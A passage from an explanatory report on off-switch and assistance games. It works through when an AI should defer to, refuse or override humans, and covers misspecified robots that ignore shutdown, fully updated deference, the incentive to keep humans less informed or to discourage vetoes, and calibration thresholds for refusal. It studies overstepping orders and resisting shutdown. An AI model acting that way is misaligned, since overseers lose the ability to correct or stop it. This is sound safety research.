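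The pair does best if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code then yields +3 or −1, modern code runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

The test from the off-switch game explains why. Acting beats waiting when the AI would still expect a good result after the human had said "stop". With legacy code, the user says "stop" exactly when she is on version 1.0, where the code works, so the AI should expect +3 from running code she would have stopped. With modern code, "stop" means that running the code would crash the computer.

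Across all four combinations, the user is right half the time and is as likely to stop good code as bad code, so someone who knew only her track record would learn nothing from her orders. But once the AI knows which code it has, her order shows for certain whether that code is good. In one case the order means the code is good, and in the other it means the code is bad. (This is this report's own calculation from the paper's payoffs.) The odds condition therefore has to use her reliability given what the AI has seen, because an AI could know exactly how often she errs overall and still give her order the wrong weight.

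### Who should decide?

An AI can leave every decision to the human without any loss if its observations add nothing about the situation to what the human already sees. The paper calls such observations redundant. If the human's observations are redundant instead, the AI never needs to wait for her. Neither result requires anyone to know all the facts. For example, if the pharmacy AI reads only a chart that the physician has also read, it can leave the dose to the physician, even though neither of them knows whether the ward's scale was accurate. The AI's observations are also redundant in the original off-switch game, because the robot knows nothing that the human does not.

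When each side knows something useful, the AI may have reason to act alone even if it is the worse judge overall. In the File Deletion Game, a user who makes every decision gets 1. An AI that makes every decision gets 0.5, because running legacy code is worth 1 on average and running modern code is worth 0. But the best arrangement has the AI act alone half the time, because in some cases it has evidence that the user lacks and that changes what her order means.

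If the AI can share its evidence with the human, doing so and waiting for her decision is still better than acting alone. If the AI tells the user which code it has offered her, she allows legacy code and stops modern code when she is on version 1.0, and does the reverse when she is on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* proves more generally that always waiting is optimal if the AI can report everything it observes. Overriding a rational human who shares the AI's goals is therefore justified only if the AI has evidence she lacks and something prevents it from giving her that evidence in time.

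The payoff would also be 2 if the user told the AI her version number and let it decide. Neither arrangement is better under the model's assumptions that both sides want the same thing and reason correctly. A designer who doubts either assumption about the AI has a good reason to have the AI report and the human decide.

For the pharmacy AI, sharing evidence means showing the physician the usual dose for the child's weight and asking for confirmation. In the earlier example, the AI put the chance of a slip at 30%, and declining was worth 16 points. Suppose that the physician, once shown the discrepancy, answers correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the order was a slip. Asking then gains 0.3 × 0.95 × 100 = 28.5 points from slips that the physician corrects and loses 0.7 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.7 points from sound orders that the physician wrongly withdraws, for a total of 27.8. If the physician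 confirms the 20 milligrams, the AI's probability of a slip falls from 30% to about 2%. That is far below the 17% at which declining becomes worthwhile, so it should prepare the dose. (The 95% is invented, and it assumes that the physician actually looks again before answering.)

### More information can mean less deference

It would be natural to expect an AI to defer more as the human learns more or as the AI learns less. Neither is always true. The paper's example of a better-informed human has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, all equally likely:

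| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, she stops the code whenever that digit is 1, because the four payoffs in those rows average −0.75. The AI then does best to wait with both types of code, for an expected payoff of 1. If she sees the whole number, she can also allow code on version 1.1, where the payoff averages +0.5. This rule works for code B but is wrong for code A on both older versions, because she stops it on 1.0, where it would gain 1, and allows it on 1.1, where it loses 2. The AI now does best to run code A without asking and wait only with code B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, while the AI defers half as often.

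*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives an example in which an AI that knows less asks the human less often. An assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and the code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. The fix is worth 2, 3 or 4 respectively to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. When asked, novices accept and experts refuse. An assistant that can tell all three bug levels apart asks when there are few or some bugs and acts without asking when there are many, because then even an expert gains. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" has to treat them alike. It acts without asking in both cases, because an expert loses 1 when there are some bugs but gains 2 when there are many, which is better on average than letting her refuse. It therefore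 asks at only one of the three bug levels, while the better-informed assistant asks at two.

In both examples, changing what someone knows changes which sets of cases the pair can act on, and the best available set may require more or less waiting. If both sides play optimally, better information never lowers the payoff, so the human in the first example is better off with the AI that defers less.

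Limited communication can have the same effect. In one example, the AI can make three different observations, two of them rare. If it can't send any message, it always waits. If it has three messages, it reports what it saw and always waits. With only two, it uses them to tell the human which rare observation it has made and acts alone on the common one. If each rare observation has a probability of 5%, the AI waits only 10% of the time. (With the payoffs as printed, a policy of always waiting does equally well with two messages. Raising one of the payoffs by half breaks the tie, by a calculation done here.)

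Restricting what the human can say to the AI may also make it wait less often, but in the paper's example the restriction makes the AI more cautious. When the human can send one of two messages, the AI waits in 40% of cases, acts alone in 20% and switches itself off in 40%. When she can send nothing, it waits in 20% of cases, switches itself off in 80% and never acts alone. How often an AI waits is therefore a poor measure of how often it overrides the human.

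Some of this depends on the human inferring something from the AI's decision to wait for her. In the File Deletion Game, a user who knows the AI's policy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. The paper also considers a human who ignores such hints and judges only from what she sees. The results about better-informed humans and less-informed AIs still hold, but with this kind of human, more information can do harm. In one example, a more detailed view makes her veto an act that the AI could have steered to a good outcome, and the expected payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An AI that maximised the payoff might then prefer to keep her less informed, which is a reason not to let the AI alone decide what the human sees.

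The paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. It also warns that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about, so she may not want a policy that avoids shutdown to raise the payoff. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi responds by ranking deference strictly above task reward, and proves that an agent with these priorities accepts correction even in the partially observable game. In the File Deletion Game, such an agent would presumably wait with legacy code too, and get a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4.

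### The price of a question

All of these results assume that asking has no downside. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* cites Freedman and Gleave (2022) as showing that the main results of the original off-switch game also need this assumption. If asking has a downside, an AI that serves the human's interests will sometimes act without asking, even if the human never errs.

In the hotel example, when Rob was 90% sure that Alice wanted the room, booking at once was worth 40 points and asking first was worth 40.5. If interrupting Alice reduces the value of asking by more than half a point, Rob should book without asking. When he was less sure, asking was worth 8 points more than booking, so he should still ask if the interruption reduces that value by less than 8 points.

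A price also makes overconfidence more dangerous. Suppose the room is really worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, but Rob believes it is worth between −10 and 90. If questions are free, the error does no harm, because Rob asks anyway and Alice gives the right answer. If a question costs 1 point, Rob thinks it isn't worth asking and books at once. Alice gets 10 on average when she could have had 18 − 1 = 17. With free questions and a reliable human, an AI can be badly calibrated and still behave well, provided it isn't completely certain. With costly questions, its behaviour depends on its probabilities even when the human is perfect. (These figures are worked out here from the earlier example.)

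The difficulty of asking a human for her view does not justify disobeying her order, because the order already tells the AI her view. An AI that books a room without asking can still cancel it when told to. Showing her new evidence and waiting for her to reconsider may still take significant time or effort. In the morphine case, this takes a few minutes, and asking is better than declining as long as it loses fewer than 27.8 − 16 = 11.8 points. If a car is about to hit someone, there may be no time to explain anything to the driver. Authority to refuse is most useful in situations like this, where the AI has evidence that the human lacks and a delay would do as much damage as the wrong decision.

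### The Oversight Game

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) penalize both asking and supervising, and model the interaction over many steps. They start with a trained agent and do not modify it. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and a control layer around it chooses either to "play" (go ahead) or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses either to "trust" or to "oversee".

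| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human may replace the action or shut the system down |

The human can intervene only if the AI asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is too expensive or impossible. The rule gives the AI nearly the highest level of authority, because an AI that plays instead of asking carries on even if the human wanted to step in. Safety then depends on whether the AI has an incentive to ask.

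Their main theorem gives conditions under which the AI can safely follow its own incentives. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means a single shared function, the potential, tracks what each player gains by changing its own policy. A player's total value is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other player does. The theorem also needs an "ask-burden" assumption, that the human's remainder does not fall when the AI switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

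Suppose the AI switches from asking to playing at some state and does at least as well, while the human's policy stays the same. The AI's remainder depends only on the human's policy, so it does not change, and the potential cannot fall. The human's value changes by the same amount as the potential, plus any change in her own remainder. Under the ask-burden assumption, her remainder does not fall either, so she is no worse off. The same argument applies to each further step towards autonomy, as long as each one benefits the AI.

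The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. The simplest way is to give both players the same reward, but then the conclusion that what is good for the AI is good for the human is true by construction. Overman and Bayati also describe a protocol in which the overseer can only shut the system down and each question burdens the human. It requires that the human value the outcome of the proposed action at least as much as the AI does. This excludes an AI that values its plan more than the human does, which is the case a supervisor would most worry about.

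They also bound the human's loss when the match is imperfect. If each player's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch to playing that benefits the AI can leave the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. At γ = 0.99, the value they use to train their gridworld agent, the bound is 400κ. A private bias of 0.1 per step could then lose the human up to 40 points, nearly as much as the 50-point penalty for a safety violation in the same experiment. Actual losses may be much smaller than this worst case, but even a slight divergence in the AI's interests quickly weakens the guarantee.

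A stronger result holds if the two players share a reward. The designer lists the unsafe actions, penalises them heavily, and adds a small penalty for each question and each act of oversight. If some pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, there is a safe pair that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the small penalties further on its own without giving up safety.

### What the experiments found

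In the simpler experiment, an agent learned to cross a grid along dirt paths, and the researchers then placed lava across its route. The simulated human recognised lava but did not know the way to the goal, so when it intervened it picked a random safe move. About 15% of runs ended in a violation early in training, but this fell to zero within 2,500 rounds. Over the same period, the share of steps on which the AI asked and the human oversaw dropped from about 50% to 28%. An overseer that can recognise the danger can therefore be useful even if it knows much less about the task than the agent.

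The main experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or payments and the user's instructions leave something out. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one to act as the assistant and one to play the human overseer. After training, the assistant asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

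One scenario shows the benefit of asking selectively. A user wants a smart lock to admit everyone invited to a party that starts at 8 PM. The assistant has an 80% chance of picking the wrong guest list and a 75% chance of granting access with no end time, and either mistake loses 40 points. Finishing the task earns 30. Never asking is therefore worth 30 − 32 − 30 = −32. Asking at every step is worth about −18, because each supervised step loses 6 points, 3 for the question and 3 for the oversight. Overman and Bayati value asking only at the two risky steps at about +21. The value is nearer +11 after subtracting 6 points for each of those steps and allowing for the 30% chance that the first check halts the task, as they do for constant asking. Selective asking is still clearly the best of the three.

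These results are better evidence about coordination than about judgement. The text that the assistant reads at a risky step often states what is missing, such as an end time the user didn't give, so the assistant does not have to notice the omission itself. Oversight in these scenarios always prevents the violation, which makes the overseer as reliable as the perfect human in the off-switch game. The assistant and the overseer also see the same state, so the AI has no private evidence of the kind that matters in the File Deletion Game. Both learn from one reward that the designers wrote. If that reward leaves out a harm, both will learn that there is no need to ask about it.

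## What if the AI is wrong about the human's values or competence?

A reward that leaves out a harm is an example of misspecification, an error in the assumptions of an AI's model. An AI that infers its reward from a human's behaviour can also be misspecified, because its designers still choose which values it considers and how it expects the human to behave.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied how errors about a human's values or competence affect a robot that may refuse orders. In each round of their model, a supervision POMDP, a human orders an action, and the robot carries out either that action or another one. The robot knows which features of an action might matter to the human, but not how much weight she gives each. It infers the weights from her orders, which are sometimes mistaken. Its uncertainty shrinks as it sees more orders,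 whereas in the off-switch game that uncertainty was given.

Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the robot can expect from choosing its own action instead of following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

If the robot's model is right, disobeying can serve the human better than obeying. The optimal robot averages over all the weights the human might have, given her orders so far, and picks the action that is best for that average. Its autonomy advantage is never negative, and it is blindly obedient only if the human is perfectly rational. In that case, her latest order is the best action under every set of weights that fits her orders, so it is also the best on average.

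Suppose the same two options come up every day, one worth 10 to the human and the other worth nothing, and she orders the better one 80% of the time. An obedient robot earns 8 a day on average. A robot that starts with no idea which option is better will be 99% sure after about 7 orders, and can then earn almost 10 a day. If the human is right only 60% of the time, obedience earns 6, so the eventual gain from autonomy doubles from 2 a day to 4. But each order is now weaker evidence, and the robot needs about 60 of them to become 99% sure. These figures are this report's own calculations. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the long-run gain from autonomy was also larger when the human made more errors, but took longer to appear.

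### Values missing from the model

These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Milli and colleagues dropped this assumption in simulations with 10 actions and 10 features that mattered to the human. They set the noise parameter β to 2, which made the human about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth 2 points less. The robots acted on a maximum-likelihood estimate, the feature weights that made the orders so far most probable.

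Robots missing some of the features obeyed less than they would have with the right model, and could earn less than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with unnecessary features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

Missing features do more damage than superfluous ones because they leave the robot unable to make sense of some orders. Suppose a delivery robot scores routes on speed and scenery, and three routes score −1, 0 and +1 on both. (The scores are from an example by Milli and colleagues; the routes are invented.) No weights make the middle route the single best, because the third wins if the two weights add up to a positive number, the first wins if the sum is negative, and all three tie if it is zero. A human might order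 the middle route because it is the only one that avoids a school at closing time. A robot with no feature for schools can at best conclude that she is indifferent between the three. A superfluous feature, by contrast, gives the robot one more possible reason for an order.

Milli and colleagues use this difference to test the model. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features can nearly always find weights that justify a single order considered alone. The robot therefore begins by obeying, for the first ten orders in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether the weights that best explain that order would have led it to choose the same action. If they nearly always would, the robot starts to use its own judgement. If not, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying permanently. Robots with missing features earned more with this test than without it, and robots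 with a complete model did as well as before.

The test can detect a missing value only if that value affects the orders given in the trial period. If the human cares about something that matters only in a rare emergency, ten ordinary orders are unlikely to reveal it, and the robot may first encounter that value while deciding whether to refuse.

### Misjudging the human's competence

An optimal robot may also be wrong about how often the human makes mistakes, and this can change whether it obeys her. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that she prefers option A to option B by 2 points, and a 20% chance that she prefers B by 2 points. She orders B. If the robot believes that β, which is higher for a more error-prone human, is 2, then the order is 2.7 times as likely from someone who prefers B. This raises the probability that she prefers B from 20% to 40%, so the robot gives her A. If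 it believes that β is 1, the order is 7.4 times as likely from someone who prefers B, the probability rises to 65%, and the robot gives her B.

A maximum-likelihood robot gives her B in both cases, because it has no prior that could outweigh the order. More generally, the probability of an order depends only on the feature weights divided by β. If the robot believes that β is twice its true value, it doubles its estimate of every weight, and its ranking of the actions does not change. Milli and colleagues also prove that the maximum-likelihood robot will follow the human's first order if at least one robot that acts on an estimate of her weights would. They count this as an advantage because it gives the human the benefit of the doubt early on. But the robot ignores any prior reason to distrust an order, so it would give a toddler the same benefit of the doubt.

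This protection covers errors about how noisy the human's choices are, but not other kinds of error. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied a learner that assumes people choose better actions more often, with some noise. They proved that the learner still ranks all courses of action correctly if it assumes the wrong noise level, and that no other misspecification of the human's behaviour is harmless in this sense.

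Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one of their examples, a human walks to a small reward nearby because she cannot see far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes she only makes random errors infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one. People still learning a task present a similar problem. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, earlier methods assumed that the human's way of choosing stays fixed.

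Even a perfectly rational human may be unable to correct a robot that misreads why she acts. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. One block already stands on another, and the human wants one of two shapes. The first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

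Suppose she wants the first shape and places her block at the side. The robot assumes that she is building as if she were alone. It reasons that she would certainly have made this move if she wanted the first shape, and would have made it half the time if she wanted the second. The move therefore doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot started out more than two-thirds sure of the second shape, that is not enough, and it puts the next block on top. If she places her own block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side. Either way, it completes the shape she did not want. (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out stranger moves, such as placing a block far away, which might make the robot stop.)

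The problem disappears if the robot assumes that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she wanted the second shape, she would have placed the block on top, which is unambiguous, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants the first. This assumption makes the robot easier to correct when the right goal is on its list, but it can't add a goal that is missing from the list.

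Errors about values and errors about competence can also reinforce each other. Suppose a pharmacy AI has no concept of opioid tolerance and works with a palliative-care physician who is right about 98% of orders. Of every 100 orders, 28 are high doses that suit patients with a tolerance. The AI counts these as mistakes, along with the 2 real ones, and concludes that the physician is right only 70% of the time. By the odds condition for the off-switch game, with equal stakes, the confidence that the AI needs before the order to justify overriding it falls from 98% to 70%. The missing concept therefore makes the AI too sure that a high dose is wrong and also lowers the confidence it needs to refuse. (The numbers are invented for this report.)

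### Why a faulty robot may ignore the off switch

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that misspecification can entirely remove the incentive to accept shutdown. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's values. The robot knows that both cases are equally likely. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error has turned the −50 into +54.

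A robot with the sign error values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the action loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Even if the other 95% go as well as possible, the average is −1.05, by this report's own calculation.

A shutdown option worth 0 does not help, because the faulty robot still prefers an outcome worth 2 or 54. The robot believes the human errs less than 1% of the time, so a stop order should be strong evidence. But neither of the values it considers possible would give her a reason to stop it, so it can only explain the order as one of her rare mistakes. The delivery robot had the same problem with the order to avoid the school.

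The robot in this example has the right prior about the human's values and updates it by Bayes' rule, but the error in the reward function makes its updated beliefs incorrect, and further orders do not correct them. Milli and colleagues' guarantee that an autonomous robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one does not apply here, because it assumes that the updated beliefs are correct.

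If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can get 0.9 on average in the same game. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing. The designers could instead make the reward exactly equal to what the robot would have expected to get by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch has a small downside for the robot, but fails if avoiding it has a small benefit.

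Carey also gives a case in which the initial period of obedience would not reveal a flaw in the robot's model. A human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the model treats the two as the same action. The robot therefore predicts every order correctly during this period, then starts choosing for itself and performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down after the period ends.

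According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers have debated whether this kind of disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey does. The two papers disagree less than this implies, because which one it is depends on whether the robot's model is right. Milli and colleagues also recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

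### Fully updated deference

The problem of fully updated deference, discussed earlier, is an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. An AI may prefer to keep learning about human values rather than be shut down, and once it has learned all it expects to, it has no further reason to defer.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that thinks humans are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips but still cannot tell whether humans want red paperclips or yellow staples.

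If the AI could only guess which theory is right or let the humans switch it off, it might do best to let them. But it expects to do better still if it resists, finds out which theory is right and acts on it, like the robot that followed the records rather than the human. The AI can reason this way before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will finish.

If one of the AI's two theories of what the humans want is right, its resistance leaves them better off. If they want something that neither theory includes, the AI still expects a good result but may achieve nothing they value. Full updating is therefore dangerous mainly when the AI's model of human values is misspecified.

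An AI can also resist human control without fighting over the off switch. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that regards its goal as settled has a reason to make humans less likely to use their veto, which it can do without harming anyone. Clark adds that people disagree about how common such agents are, and that the argument does not cover agents that are truly uncertain about their goals.

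Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley develops assistance games, replied to the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell argues that an AI can become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true one zero probability. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of its remaining theories, and that average may be far from what humans value.

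Russell also argues that small errors need not matter. If the prior leaves out the true goal but includes one that gives humans 99.9% of the achievable value, humans will probably still do far better with the AI than alone. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can state a learning rule that would come so close. If someone could, humans would never need to switch off the resulting AI, but they would still be unable to do so if the rule turned out to contain a mistake.

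Russell's third reply is that "keep observing" is an action that humans may want to stop, for example if the AI is blocking a railway line. The off-switch argument then gives the AI a reason to let them stop it. This is right as long as the AI expects their decision to be evidence about whether it should continue. A misspecified AI may wrongly expect that it won't be, as Carey's robot did.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether an AI can end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing will correct. Carey's example shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. In the exchange, Yudkowsky does not prove that every rule anyone could state would end far from human values. Russell's 99.9% figure measures how good the outcome would be, not how accurate an AI's assumptions must be to achieve it.

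### How small an error is enough?

Researchers have tried to answer this using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behaviour and the AI's model of it can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a person whose biases fall on exactly the actions the AI happens to observe, a case they consider unlikely in practice.

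Strong log-concavity roughly means that a person who already prefers an option never switches away from it as its reward rises. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's real behaviour and the AI's model of it. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values, so the bound is weak when very different rewards fit the behaviour almost equally well.

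Hong and colleagues used small grid worlds and a moon-landing game to test how errors in an AI's model of a human affect its estimate of what the human wants. The simulated humans overestimated their control, were short-sighted or were still learning. The researchers also collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached the pad. As the AI's model of these players became more accurate, so did its estimate of where they were trying to land. The researchers saw no sign that a small error in the model led to a terrible estimate.

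Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object to Hong and colleagues measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank courses of action in opposite orders. Their own measure runs from 0, when the rankings are identical, to 1. They prove that if an AI is even slightly wrong about how heavily a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, a distance at which the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one.

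An example made up for this report shows how a tiny error about a person's discount rate can grow. Suppose a plan gains her 9,000 points now and loses her 10,000 one step later. If she values a point in the next step at 0.90 of a point now, she is indifferent to the plan. An AI that assumes 0.91 can explain her indifference by supposing that the gain is 9,100 points. At her actual discount rate, this overvalues the plan by 100 points, which may be more than everything else at stake.

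Skalse and Abate's results concern what an AI can guarantee over all possible reward functions, so they do not imply that small errors usually do great harm. Experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that such errors often don't, at least in simple games. Skalse and Abate note that considering fewer reward functions might restore some guarantees, but only if the true one remains among them. A designer who narrows the list to make inference more stable therefore risks leaving out one of the human's values, the error that made Milli and colleagues' robots too disobedient.

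More data may not correct an AI's mistake about a person's values. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) separates the error in an inferred reward into two parts, one due to limited data and the other to the learner's inaccurate model of its surroundings. Collecting more of the person's choices shrinks the first part but does not by itself shrink the second, so the learner can become more confident in an inferred reward that is still wrong.

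### Confidence in good faith

Carey's faulty robot is certain that the risky action is better than shutting down, because it calculates a positive reward for the action under both of the values it considers possible. The action is better in only half of these cases, so such robots are 100% confident in a claim that is true 50% of the time. The robot calculates its confidence correctly from its assumptions and reports it honestly. Asking how sure it is would not expose the error, because the answer comes from the same faulty reward function.

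Comparing the AI's claims with what happened can expose the error, but only if the record isn't based on the same assumptions. Suppose the pharmacy AI with no concept of tolerance assigns a 95% probability to each high dose being a mistake. If the hospital's log marks every dose above the standard table as an error, the AI will look underconfident, because every dose it flagged will count as a mistake. If the log instead records how the patients fared, 28 of the 30 orders the AI counted as mistakes will turn out to have been sound.

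## How much calibration error can each level of authority tolerate?

A hospital that checks its pharmacy AI's refusals against patient outcomes will probably find that the AI was right somewhat more or less often than its stated confidence implied. A gap of two percentage points can be harmless at one level of authority and disastrous at another. This section uses standard decision theory to derive the gap that each level can tolerate. A few steps match published results, which are cited where they apply.

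### The refusal threshold

Suppose a rightful refusal brings a benefit G and a wrongful one does harm L. If q is the AI's final confidence that refusing is right, then refusing has an expected gain of q × G and an expected loss of (1 − q) × L. As in the off-switch game, refusing is better than obeying when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. This happens when q exceeds the refusal threshold K/(1 + K), where K is the loss ratio L/G.

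In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer gave the same formula for how probable a disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) states this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This equals K/(1 + K) when K is H/B. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

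Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula counts harm twice if the disease is defined partly by the outcome that treatment should prevent. A hospital could make the same mistake with orders. Most of the tenfold errors that Doherty and Donnell counted did not harm the patient. If "bad order" means a tenfold error, G should be an average that includes the harmless errors. If it means an order that would injure the child, q is smaller and G is the full value of preventing an injury. Combining the smaller q with the averaged G would make the AI refuse too rarely.

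Now suppose that stopping a bad morphine order is worth 100 points at every level of authority. (These numbers are illustrative and replace the earlier ones.) A needless question does 1 point of harm by taking up the physician's time. Wrongly declining does 10, because the pharmacist has to prepare the syringe. A wrongful block does 100, because the child waits in pain. Wrongly keeping the lock in place after the head pharmacist has ordered it to end does 9,900, because the child goes without the drug for longer and the hospital's staff cannot stop a machine in their own dispensary.

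| Level of authority | Harm of a wrongful refusal | Loss ratio K | Refusal threshold | Overstatement that rules out refusing | Understatement that rules out staying silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 99 points | 1 point |
| Decline | 10 | 0.1 | 9% | 91 points | 9 points |
| Block | 100 | 1 | 50% | 50 points | 50 points |
| Continue against a stop order | 9,900 | 99 | 99% | 1 point | 99 points |

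The thresholds compare each kind of refusal with obeying, not with the other kinds. At 60% confidence, a block is worth 60 − 40 = 20 points, so it beats obeying. But a question is worth 60 − 0.4 = 59.6 points if it stops a bad order as reliably as a lock does. The higher levels are useful only when the milder ones have failed or there is no time for them.

The harm of 9,900 is the most debatable figure in the table. If the harm were 900, the threshold would be 90%, and if it were 99,900, the threshold would be 99.9%. An AI that misjudges the harm can therefore err as badly as one that misjudges the probability. Suppose it believes the harm is 900 when it is really 9,900, and keeps the lock in place with a well-calibrated confidence of 95%. It would value the refusal at 95 − 45 = 50 points, when the actual value is 95 − 495 = −400.

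### When reported certainty is not enough

Suppose the AI overstates its confidence by a fixed amount b, so that refusals it reports with confidence q are right only q − b of the time. It cannot report more than 100%, so even its most confident refusals are right with probability 1 − b. They are worth making only if 1 − b exceeds K/(1 + K), which requires

b < 1/(1 + K)

Suppose a wrongful refusal does K times as much harm as a rightful refusal does good. An AI that overstates its confidence by 1/(1 + K) or more then cannot justify refusing, whatever confidence it reports. This margin is 50 percentage points when K is 1, 10 points when K is 9, 1 point when K is 99, and 0.1 points when K is 999. It shrinks almost in inverse proportion to K because it is also the largest share of refusals that can be wrong before their harm outweighs the benefit of the rightful ones. When K is 99, for example,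 one wrongful refusal cancels the benefit of 99 rightful ones.

Suppose an AI says it is certain and is right 98% of the time. As a blocker, it gains 98 × 100 points in every hundred refusals and loses 2 × 100, for a net 9,600 out of a possible 10,000. If it continues against stop orders with the same reliability, it gains 9,800 points in every hundred refusals and loses 19,800. The hospital then loses an average of 100 points per refusal, as much as it loses by letting a bad order through.

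Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, reach the same limit with a medical example. A model is always certain that a patient will have some condition, but the true probability is 1 − α. A needless treatment does m − 1 times as much harm as a correct one does good, so treating everyone has a net benefit of 1 − αm, which is negative once α exceeds 1/m. Since m is 1 + K, this limit equals the margin above, 1/(1 + K).

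Some measured errors exceed even the 50-point margin for a block. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that one AI agent predicted success on 77% of its tasks but succeeded on 22%.

An AI can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be outside the margin, because ECE averages over all predictions and the margin applies only to the most confident ones. If an AI claims certainty in 1 case out of 500, is right in half of those cases, and is perfectly calibrated otherwise, its ECE is only 0.5/500, or 0.1 percentage points. But its calibration error when it claims certainty is 50 points, which is 49 points outside the margin for continuing against a stop order.

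An AI's confidence reports can also be too coarse. If it reports whole percentages, its highest report short of certainty is 99%, so for any loss ratio above 99 it would have to claim certainty before it could refuse. A report of "100%" would not distinguish an AI that is wrong once in 200 cases from one that is wrong once in 20,000.

### Staying silent when it should ask

An AI that can only ask questions does little damage if it overestimates the chance that an order is bad, but underestimating it is dangerous. Suppose 1,000 routine orders each have a 2% chance of being a slip. Asking about all of them gains 100 points for each of the 20 slips and loses 980 points on needless questions, for a net gain of 1,020. An AI that puts the risk at 0.9% is only 1.1 percentage points off, which would usually count as excellent calibration. But 0.9% is below the 1% threshold for asking, so the AI never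 asks, and the hospital carries out all 20 bad orders.

An AI that reports no risk is right to stay silent only if the true risk is below K/(1 + K). This limit on understatement mirrors the one on overstatement, so the last two columns of the table add up to 100 points at every level. Tolerance is tight for overstatement at one end of the scale and for understatement at the other.

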